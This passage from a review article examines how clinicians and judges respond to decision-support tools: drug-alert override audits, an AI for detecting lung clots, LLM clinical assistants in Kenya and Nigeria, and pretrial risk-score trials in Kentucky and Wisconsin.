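Topaz and colleagues called this figure alarming, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether the recorded allergies were real. In about half the overrides with a stored reason at one of the hospitals, the doctor wrote that the patient had previously tolerated the drug. The software either lacked this information or did not use it. Another 31 per cent of the reasons were ambiguous, such as "pain protocol" or a single letter. Doctors had to type something to proceed, and some seem to have typed whatever was quickest.

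### Whether the overrides were right

In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, expert reviewers judged between 3.2 per cent and over 90 per cent of overrides inappropriate. The type of alert accounts for part of this range. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
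|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Reviewers in every study approved most of the allergy overrides, which fits the base-rate explanation. Their verdicts on overrides of interaction and kidney alerts were much more mixed, and the base-rate explanation cannot fully account for them. In some of these studies, doctors overrode most of the alerts, and reviewers thought most of those overrides were wrong.

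The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' standards. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. Doctors accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 interaction alerts and overrode the rest. The researchers picked the 62 providers with the highest override rates, reviewed eight overrides by each, and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. Poly and colleagues list another outpatient study from the same three years, by several of the same researchers. Doctors in that study also overrode about 60 per cent of interaction alerts, but reviewers judged only 12 per cent of the overrides appropriate.

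The override rates were nearly identical, so the gap between 68 and 12 per cent must come largely from how the reviewers chose or judged the cases. Choosing the heaviest overriders would, if anything, be expected to lower the 68 per cent figure. A likelier cause is how reviewers treated promises to monitor the patient. A reviewer who accepts the promise will approve many more overrides than one who checks the chart for the blood test.

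Of the 158 inappropriate overrides in the Harvard sample, 34 put patients at increased risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels, and 26 increased the risk of heart damage. We cannot tell from the reviewers' verdicts how many patients were harmed.

### Harm to patients

Few studies have measured harm to patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues found that five of their 23 did, and in all five, adverse drug events were more common after inappropriate overrides. An intensive care study of dose alerts found 1.3 adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 per 100 inappropriate ones. Another intensive care study, which counted potential as well as actual events, found 2.74 per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate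 overrides in that study were also associated with intensive care stays 2.25 days longer.

These comparisons suggest that reviewers can identify the more dangerous overrides, but they don't prove that following the alert would have prevented the harm. The sickest patients take more drugs and have fewer safe alternatives, so their doctors may override more alerts inappropriately, and their outcomes may be worse even when doctors follow the alerts.

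Appropriate overrides can also lead to more total harm than inappropriate ones because there are more of them. Reviewers judged 88.8 per cent of the overrides in the dose study appropriate, or 888 of every 1,000. At the rates above, about 12 adverse events would follow those 888 overrides and about 6 would follow the 112 inappropriate ones, so a hospital that eliminated every inappropriate override would still see most of the adverse events.

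Hospitals have recorded millions of overrides but have learned little about what happened to the patients afterwards. Evidence on whether the alerts help patients is also thin. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight trials or prospective studies, published from 1990 to the end of 2024, that compared care with and without interaction-checking software. It describes the effect on patient outcomes as unproven. For allergy alerts, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* found a single study of outcomes, in which adverse events after overrides were infrequent.

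### Testing the fatigue explanation

Ancker and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two fatigue mechanisms, overload and desensitisation. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

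The researchers estimated how clinicians' acceptance rates varied with each of several features of their work, holding the others constant. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with an acceptance rate 0.70 times as high (incidence rate ratio, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). If a clinician who received three reminders per visit accepted 20 per cent of them, a similar clinician who received four would accept about 14 per cent, and one who received five about 10 per cent.

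Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent (a ratio of 0.90) for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Repeats made up less than 16.5 per cent of reminders for a quarter of the clinicians and more than 35.1 per cent for another quarter. An increase from 16.5 to 35.1 per cent would cut acceptance by about a third.

The number of patients or visits clinicians had in a year made no detectable difference to how many reminders they accepted. Ancker and colleagues therefore support a narrow version of overload, in which clinicians struggle to sort useful messages from useless ones during a complicated visit, but not the idea that busy clinicians in general stop responding.

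Their results would also fit the base-rate explanation. The researchers compared different clinicians rather than following each one through lighter and heavier periods. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have received a larger share of useless ones, in which case they were right to accept a smaller share. The researchers could not check this because reviewing more than a million messages by hand was not feasible.

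After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent after accepting it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 per cent. Hospitals could stop repeating drug alerts after an override and lose almost nothing, because the repeats changed the decision about once in a thousand times.

The test of desensitisation was weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients. The researchers thought that later in the season many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become used to the format long before the six new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial with a different result,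 in which doctors received alerts asking them to recruit patients for research. They responded to about half of the alerts at first and to about 35 per cent after 36 weeks.

Ancker and colleagues also found that nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 per cent of drug alerts and physicians 0.2 per cent. The difference remained after they adjusted for how complex the patients' cases were. They suggested that nurse practitioners, who have less training in pharmacology, may rely more on the software, and noted earlier reports that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely.

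The question remains unsettled partly because researchers seldom define alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

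Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure of alert fatigue. Researchers would establish a baseline rate of appropriate responses to alerts, then look for a statistically significant and lasting fall below it, after allowing for other influences. A rise in correct overrides would therefore not count as fatigue. None of the audits above meets this standard. Bryant and colleagues had four days of data and no baseline, and Topaz and colleagues had ten years of data but did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

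Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. They reason that fatigue would make the rates similarly high for every type, because tired readers do not distinguish between them. In the Percocet example, doctors did distinguish between types. High override rates in hospitals therefore seem to come mostly from alerts that are not worth following and partly from reduced attention, though the size of that reduction is unknown.

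### Removing alerts

If most alerts are not worth following, the obvious remedy is to remove the bad ones. Eighteen of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined ways to reduce alert fatigue. Common approaches were filtering alerts by severity or clinical relevance and considering the patient's own data, such as laboratory results.

Removing alerts often lowers the override rate less than hospitals hope. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* reports that rates stayed high even after adjustments significantly cut the number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after it removed irrelevant interaction alerts.

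Even that fall does not show that pharmacists were paying more attention. If they had accepted 7 alerts in every 100, and the hospital then removed 50 that everyone overrode, they would still accept the same 7, now out of 50, and the override rate would fall from 93 to 86 per cent. Pharmacists would save time, but patients would benefit only if pharmacists also began to accept valid alerts that they had previously missed, which an override rate does not measure.

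In the Boston allergy data, doctors overrode 863 of every 1,000 alerts. In 54 per cent of the overrides with a stored reason, the doctor wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug or had no allergy. If the software could recognise and suppress all of these, about 530 alerts would remain, and doctors would still override 74 per cent of them. Removing almost half of the interruptions would be a large improvement for doctors, but somebody who looked only at the override rate might think that little had changed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* pursues this approach by using the drug tolerances already noted in patients' records.

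Ranking alerts by severity is another common proposal. Poly and colleagues recommend that the software block orders that trigger the most serious interaction alerts and show the least serious alerts passively. Bryant and colleagues cite earlier research in which ranking interaction alerts by severity increased compliance. But a severity label alone may not be enough, since doctors at one academic centre in Poly and colleagues' review overrode 95.6 per cent of interaction alerts and 96 per cent of those about major interactions.

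### A system with a low override rate

Studies of some newer software report much lower override rates. *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, by Poly, Islam and Li, examined MedGuard, which compares prescriptions with patients' diagnoses, at a teaching hospital in Taipei in January 2021. The software raised alerts on only 2.67 per cent of prescriptions, and physicians overrode 545 of 1,409 alerts, or 38.7 per cent. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of the overrides and judged only 2.2 per cent appropriate. The researchers concluded that MedGuard could reduce alert fatigue.

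Few of the alerts that the hospital's physicians accepted led them to change the drug. The study's departmental figures add up to 72 alerts that physicians accepted by changing the prescription, about 5 per cent of all alerts, and 571 that they accepted without changing anything. The remaining alerts are in neither category. If acceptance meant changing the prescription, as it did in many of the older audits, the override rate would be about 95 per cent, slightly higher than in Bryant and colleagues' hospitals.

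The verdict on the overrides also needs caution, partly because the researchers who judged them were affiliated with AESOP Technology, MedGuard's maker. In addition, some alerts flagged a drug because it did not fit a recorded diagnosis, for example a tranquilliser for a patient whose record listed only chronic sinusitis. The patient may well have had an unrecorded reason to take it, in which case the doctor was right to prescribe it and the record was incomplete.

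### A warning that was hard to override

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to make one important alert much harder to ignore. It warned about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom called the pair one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter".

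Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". An ordinary alert lets the doctor carry on, and a hard stop blocks the order completely. This alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospital's existing procedure, which relied on pharmacists to intervene. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

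The clinicians' prescriptions triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians who faced the nearly hard stop gave the desired response 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. The trial was randomised, so the difference of about 44 percentage points measures the effect of the design. That difference may overstate the advantage over pharmacists, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order after the ten minutes had passed.

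The university's Institutional Review Board, which oversees research on human subjects, stopped the trial early, after about six months, because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had received one of the two drugs late when they needed it. None of them was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

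The delays occurred because some overrides of this alert are correct. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals receive both drugs, and Penn Medicine says the combination is sometimes warranted, for example in HIV patients. The inconvenient procedure reduced overrides in general, including some by doctors with good reasons. After the trial, two of the hospitals chose to have a pharmacist call the prescriber about every order for both drugs. The pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the combination, which neither version of the alert could do, and they can decide together whether to change the prescription.

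## Usage records of diagnostic and generative AI in clinics

Medication alerts follow fixed rules about drugs, while newer software reads a scan or a clinician's notes and gives an opinion on the case. Clinicians agree with some of this software far more often than they accept drug alerts. Its logs often cover every patient and include information that alert audits lack, such as what clinicians do when the software finds nothing and, in one case, what they would have done without it.

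### Lung-clot detection

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies what happened when a large American academic health system gave its radiologists software that looks for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block an artery in the lungs. To find one, a radiologist examines hundreds of cross-sectional images from a single chest scan. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists. The health system's eight sites began using the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

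If the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and a grey marker appears. For the typical radiologist, more than 99 per cent of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the software mostly gave a second opinion.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing the software's answer with the diagnosis in the radiologist's report, so nobody could register agreement by clicking a button. On average, radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of positive findings and 97 per cent of negative ones. The table shows the same comparison per 10,000 scans, based on the 53,880 scans with an AI result.

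| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a clot | 892 | 174 | 1,066 |
| Software found no clot | 157 | 8,777 | 8,934 |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative findings more readily than positive ones. But radiologists found no clot in about 90 per cent of all scans, so someone who diagnosed clots at random at the same rate would agree with about 90 per cent of the software's negative findings and 10 per cent of its positive ones. The radiologists' 84 per cent agreement with positive findings is therefore further above chance than their agreement with negative findings. In absolute numbers, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common (174 and 157).

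The table also helps explain why radiologists rejected so few flags. If we treat their diagnoses as correct, 84 per cent of the flags were true, compared with 8 per cent in the earlier example of a prescribing tool. This calculation is partly circular because the radiologists could see the software's answer before they finished their reports.

Radiologists can often agree with the software even if it changes few of their decisions. They diagnosed a clot in 10.1 per cent of scans before the rollout and 10.3 per cent afterwards. Either the software rarely changed a diagnosis, or the number of extra clots it helped find was roughly equal to the number of false diagnoses it prevented.

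### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the software's positive findings. By the second year the rate had fallen to about 12 per cent, where it roughly levelled off. Disagreement with negative findings stayed at 2 to 3 per cent throughout. Emergency department scans alone showed the same pattern, so the growing share of emergency patients does not explain the fall.

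Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patient outcomes that the flags were usually right, and sensibly trusted them more. Or they may have developed automation bias and stopped checking the flags carefully. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the flags to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability, which is close to the blame model.

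Out of every 1,000 flags, radiologists rejected 300 in the first year and 120 in the second, so they accepted 180 more. This could mean that they had learned to find clots they used to miss, or that they had begun to diagnose clots that weren't there, in which case patients may have taken blood thinners for no reason. The researchers cannot tell which patients had clots because the data contain only the software's answer and the radiologist's, with no independent verdict on each scan.

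The diagnosis rate does not settle the question either. At the average flag rate, accepting 18 per cent more of the flags would raise the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by about 1.9 percentage points. The monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7 and 14 per cent during the study, so a rise of that size would be hard to detect. It would also look the same whether the extra diagnoses were right or wrong.

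The fall may also have had nothing to do with changing attitudes. The developer improved the tool's interface during the study and linked the tool more closely to the radiologists' other software, although the researchers say its core functions stayed the same. The group of radiologists changed too. Of the 389 radiologists, 187 signed scans after the rollout, and these 187 were active for an average of about 20 months of that period. Newcomers who accepted more flags could have lowered the average even if no one's attitude changed.

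Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe patient mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent, a difference more than five times its standard error. The mortality figures therefore don't count against automation bias. They aren't evidence that the software did harm either, because the later patients came from the emergency department more often and the later period included the pandemic. Mortality is also an insensitive measure here, since only about one patient in eight had a clot. The researchers plan to estimate the software's effect using its staggered rollout and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists.

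### The experiment on chest X-rays

In an earlier experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The result, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues summarise as "automation neglect", suggests that the radiologists gave the AI's signals too little weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, and the software is nine times as likely to flag a patient who has it as one who does not. The odds of disease were 1 to 4 before the flag and should be 9 to 4 after it, a probability of 69 per cent. A radiologist who treats the flag as only three times as likely in a sick patient arrives at odds of 3 to 4, or 43 per cent, and may reject a flag that is probably right.

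The experiment and the hospital records are compatible. The experiment measured how probable radiologists thought a diagnosis was, which can reveal too little trust in the software even when the final diagnosis is correct. The hospital records contain only final diagnoses. A radiologist who sees the clot on the scan will agree with the software even if they give it no weight, so an agreement rate of 84 per cent could coexist with automation neglect.

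The 30 per cent rejection rate in the first year might reflect the same neglect in a real hospital, and the later fall might mean that this neglect fades as people get used to a tool. This would support the learning explanation. But the experiment covered a different kind of image and a different task, so the hospital radiologists' early scepticism may have had other causes.

### Differences between radiologists

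In the year of the rollout, the median radiologist rejected about 20 per cent of the software's positive findings, and the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65 per cent. By the fifth year, the median rate had fallen to zero. The 95th-percentile rate fell to 30 per cent by the second year, then rose to about 50 per cent by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that this rise may reflect radiologists returning to independent judgment after deferring too much.

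Much of this spread may be chance. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read about 7 each after the rollout, so they saw fewer than one flag each on average. The next quarter read about 40 scans each and saw roughly four flags. If every radiologist rejected 12 per cent of flags, someone who saw four would have a 60 per cent chance of rejecting none. The median can therefore be zero even if the typical radiologist does not defer completely, and a radiologist who happened to get two bad flags out of four could have a 50 per cent rejection rate.

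Women rejected 11.6 per cent of positive findings and men 18.0 per cent (p = 0.037). Years of experience and number of scans made no detectable difference. The gap between men and women may be real, but it comes from a sample of 45 women and 101 men. Testing three characteristics also gives a 14 per cent chance that at least one will appear statistically significant by luck.

The researchers also looked at how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the software's picture of a suspected clot. They divided the radiologists into four groups of 38 or 39.

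| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement with positive findings |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who engaged moderately with the alerts agreed with them most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the most engaged looked closely at the evidence and found reasons to disagree.

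The causation in the second part of this explanation could be reversed, with doubt causing the hovering. A radiologist who has read the scan and found no clot has a good reason to look at what the software flagged, whereas one who has found the clot does not. Radiologists with more doubts would then hover more and agree less.

Hovering is an imperfect sign of attention. On average, radiologists hovered over 24 per cent of alerts but agreed with 85 per cent of the findings, so they accepted most flags without opening the software's picture. They may still have examined the scan itself carefully. The log also recorded every hover as lasting exactly one minute, so it can't be used to tell whether a radiologist glanced at the picture or studied it.

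*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 35 trauma clinicians made timed decisions about simulated patients. They decided correctly more often with recommendations than without any support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. Some participants liked using the recommendations to check their own decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

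### Follow-up scans

A second scan can offer some evidence about who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8 per cent) had another within 30 days. (A figure caption in the paper gives 4,095 patients.)

When only the radiologist had found a clot, neither the radiologist nor the software found one in 54 per cent of the follow-up scans, only the radiologist again found one in 31 per cent, and both found one in 15 per cent. When the software had found a clot and the radiologist had rejected it, neither found one in 65 per cent of the follow-ups and both found one in 31 per cent.

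The follow-up scans do not prove that radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases in which they alone diagnosed a clot. Patients with a diagnosed clot usually receive treatment, so a clear scan a few weeks later may mean that the clot has dissolved. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot the first time, they both found one again in only 36 per cent of the follow-ups.

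The 31 per cent of rejected flags that both sides later accepted is more worrying. Some of those patients probably had a clot that the radiologist missed, and others may have developed one after the first scan. The reported percentages fit groups of 26 patients whose flags the radiologist had rejected and 48 for whom only the radiologist had found a clot, so the 31 per cent amounts to only 8 people. Patients who return within a month are also likely to be those whose symptoms persisted, so they are a poor guide to other patients.

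### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Generative AI can comment on nearly every part of a patient's visit, including the questions a clinician asked and the treatment they chose. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied an assistant called AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The study took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

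An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version reviews the record automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up appears for serious problems. The clinician has to acknowledge a red pop-up but does not have to change the decision.

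Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The data cover almost 40,000 visits. For the other half, the assistant ran in "shadow mode", reviewing each visit and logging its alerts without showing them. Researchers could therefore see how often clinicians fixed a flagged problem without seeing the alert, which an ordinary alert audit does not measure.

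Penda mainly measured the share of visits "left in red", in which the assistant's last review of at least one section was still red. It also tracked the share that "started red", in which the first review of at least one section was red.

| | Clinicians who saw the alerts | Clinicians in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Started red, beginning of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
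| Left in red, beginning of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

In the first month, clinicians who were given the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who were not, even though the pop-ups were compulsory and Penda's reviewers thought they were generally of high quality. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have chosen not to act. Shadowing the clinicians showed that this was partly because the software had become too slow to give its advice in time.

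Penda made the software faster and began an active campaign in March. Experienced colleagues coached clinicians on the assistant, and managers shared examples of alerts that had improved care. Each clinician also saw their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20 per cent. Clinicians at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20 per cent of visits in red to none, while those at the 90th percentile got worse towards the end. The campaign coincided with the software improvements, so the study cannot separate their effects.

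The gap between the two groups was 20 percentage points at the end of visits, but 10 to 15 of those points were already there at the start. Most of the assistant's apparent effect therefore came from clinicians whose first entries had fewer problems, and a smaller part from clinicians correcting a problem after a red alert. Some red flags also disappear without any help. In the shadow group, where nobody saw an alert, between 45 and 50 per cent of visits started red and 40 per cent ended red. An ordinary audit would have attributed those corrections to the alerts.

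Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in visits that started red as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the assistant could point them out. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red flag. Their notes grew from about 500 to 600 characters during the study, while the other group's grew from 400 to 490, and they knew that Penda was monitoring their rates.

Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the assistant reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. During the main period, they found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent and could have been due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 minutes without it.

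Some decisions to leave a visit in red were probably right. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of the visits whose diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21 per cent of those left in green. The colours were therefore informative, but more than half of the red diagnoses contained no error that the physicians considered clinically meaningful. The physicians' agreement with each other about errors was low, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29.

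### The same assistant in a randomised trial

Four days after that rollout ended, a team that included three of the same researchers began a separate trial of the assistant in 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant, enrolled 9,691 patients, and used no incentives or enforcement to encourage its use.

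An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The acceptance rate is therefore 20 or 77 per cent, depending on whether partial compliance counts.

The panel thought the clinician's decision about the advice was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. If the panel approved every decision to follow the advice fully, it disapproved of 716 of the other 805 decisions, or 89 per cent. These clinicians had less medical training than the panel, and many had less time. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being necessary, so some of the disagreement may reflect what was practical in a busy clinic.

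Patients did not clearly benefit from the assistant. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Failures were rarer than the researchers expected, so the trial could not detect a small benefit. Reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the assistant.

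Agweyu and colleagues note that partial compliance may have weakened the effect on patients. Clinicians in the control group also worked alongside colleagues who used the assistant, and some may have used it themselves during the earlier rollout, which would make the two groups more alike.

### Advice on care plans in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, could pick out the good advice from a language model. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from the model and then revised the plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans never affected patients' care, so the study does not record routine use.

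The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They changed what they would prescribe for 54 per cent of patients, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

The recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. For 100 patients the model would make 375 recommendations. A health worker who followed a third of them at random would adopt 125, of which about half would help and half would not, so the plans would change a lot but improve very little on average. This roughly matches the physicians' findings of an error in 64 per cent of the original plans and about 63 per cent of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

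The health workers were much more positive, saying the model had helped them provide better care for 95 per cent of patients and reporting an error in only 0.5 per cent of cases. When they left the study, however, 56 per cent agreed that the model's advice contained errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, so it was easier to report none.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to review the notes of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physicians who examined them had rated the original plan as harmful or thought that the revision had made a large difference. The academic doctors found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the model's advice. The examining physicians found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance. The academic doctors may have known more about long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure,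 while the examining physicians may have known more about what these patients needed or would do.

This disagreement matters for the Kenyan results because the reviewers there also judged care from written records. A language model that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than it improves the care.

### What usage logs add to alert audits

Unlike audits of medication alerts, the lung-clot records include cases in which the software missed a problem. For every 10,000 scans, radiologists diagnosed 1,049 clots, 157 of them (15 per cent) on scans that the software had cleared. This is good evidence that they were still reading those scans. If they had come to rely on the grey marker, they should have found fewer such clots over time. On average, they kept finding a clot in 2 to 3 per cent of cleared scans, but the median radiologist's share fell sharply. That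 could be because radiologists became less careful or because the software missed fewer clots.

The Kenyan and Nigerian studies also recorded decisions made without the advice. One used shadow mode, and the other saved each plan before the health worker saw the feedback. Hospitals could do the same for medication alerts by running them silently for a random half of their doctors. Comparing the two groups would show how many prescriptions the alerts changed.

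Clots that both the radiologist and the software missed do not appear in the log unless the patient returns. When patients whom both had cleared were scanned again within 30 days, both again found no clot in 87 per cent of cases. The remaining 13 per cent may include clots that formed after the first scan as well as clots that both had missed.

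## Court records and a randomised trial of pretrial risk scores

Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, a judge in a Wisconsin county court received a software recommendation in about half of bail hearings and decided the rest without one. Penda Health ran a similar trial several years later, withholding its assistant's alerts from half its clinicians. The Wisconsin results can be compared with a second trial in Utah and with Kentucky's court records, which cover a longer period.

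### How a score reaches the judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides at a first appearance hearing whether to keep the defendant in jail until the case ends, release them on conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring, or release them on a promise to return. These hearings last two to five minutes in large urban courts, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

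Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses nine facts about the defendant, mostly from the criminal record. These include age but no other demographic facts, such as race or gender. The PSA gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, that the weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

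Every jurisdiction calculates the scores the same way, but each has its own formula, called a Decision Making Framework, that combines them with local policies, laws and resources to recommend bail or release. Two defendants with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and may accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

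Pretrial risk tools predict only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six of them, including the PSA, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.67, the tool would rank such a pair correctly two times in three, so a judge has good reason to disagree with it fairly often.

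### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky's 2011 policy, which Albright studied, made risk assessment mandatory and recommended against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, an early study of such tools' effects in Kentucky, Stevenson wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" on how they affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities, although many jurisdictions were adopting them.

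The Intercept (2020) reported that in the months after the change, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Ashley Spalding, of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also said that judges were overriding the tool.

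The 13-point change is in what judges did, so it comes closer to measuring influence than an acceptance rate would. But it compares one period with another, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed in Kentucky's courts in those months. Albright's comparison of defendants with different scores deals with this problem and shows that the recommendation itself changed bail decisions.

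The fading is harder to explain. The opposite happened with the lung-clot software, whose flags radiologists rejected less often in the second year than in the first. One possible reason is that the two professions see different things afterwards. Suppose a judge follows 100 recommendations to release and ten of the defendants miss court or commit an offence. Those ten come back to the court's attention, while the judge has no particular reason to think about the other 90. The judge may come to think less of the tool even if it is as accurate as promised. Desensitisation or a few well-publicised crimes by released defendants would produce the same decline. Release rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

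Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, concluded that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". To measure how judges use a tool, researchers need to know what the same judges would do without it.

### The Dane County trial

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores and judges' decisions. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Nobody else knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

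In every hearing the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the county, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the arrest or the criminal record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court that costs nothing.

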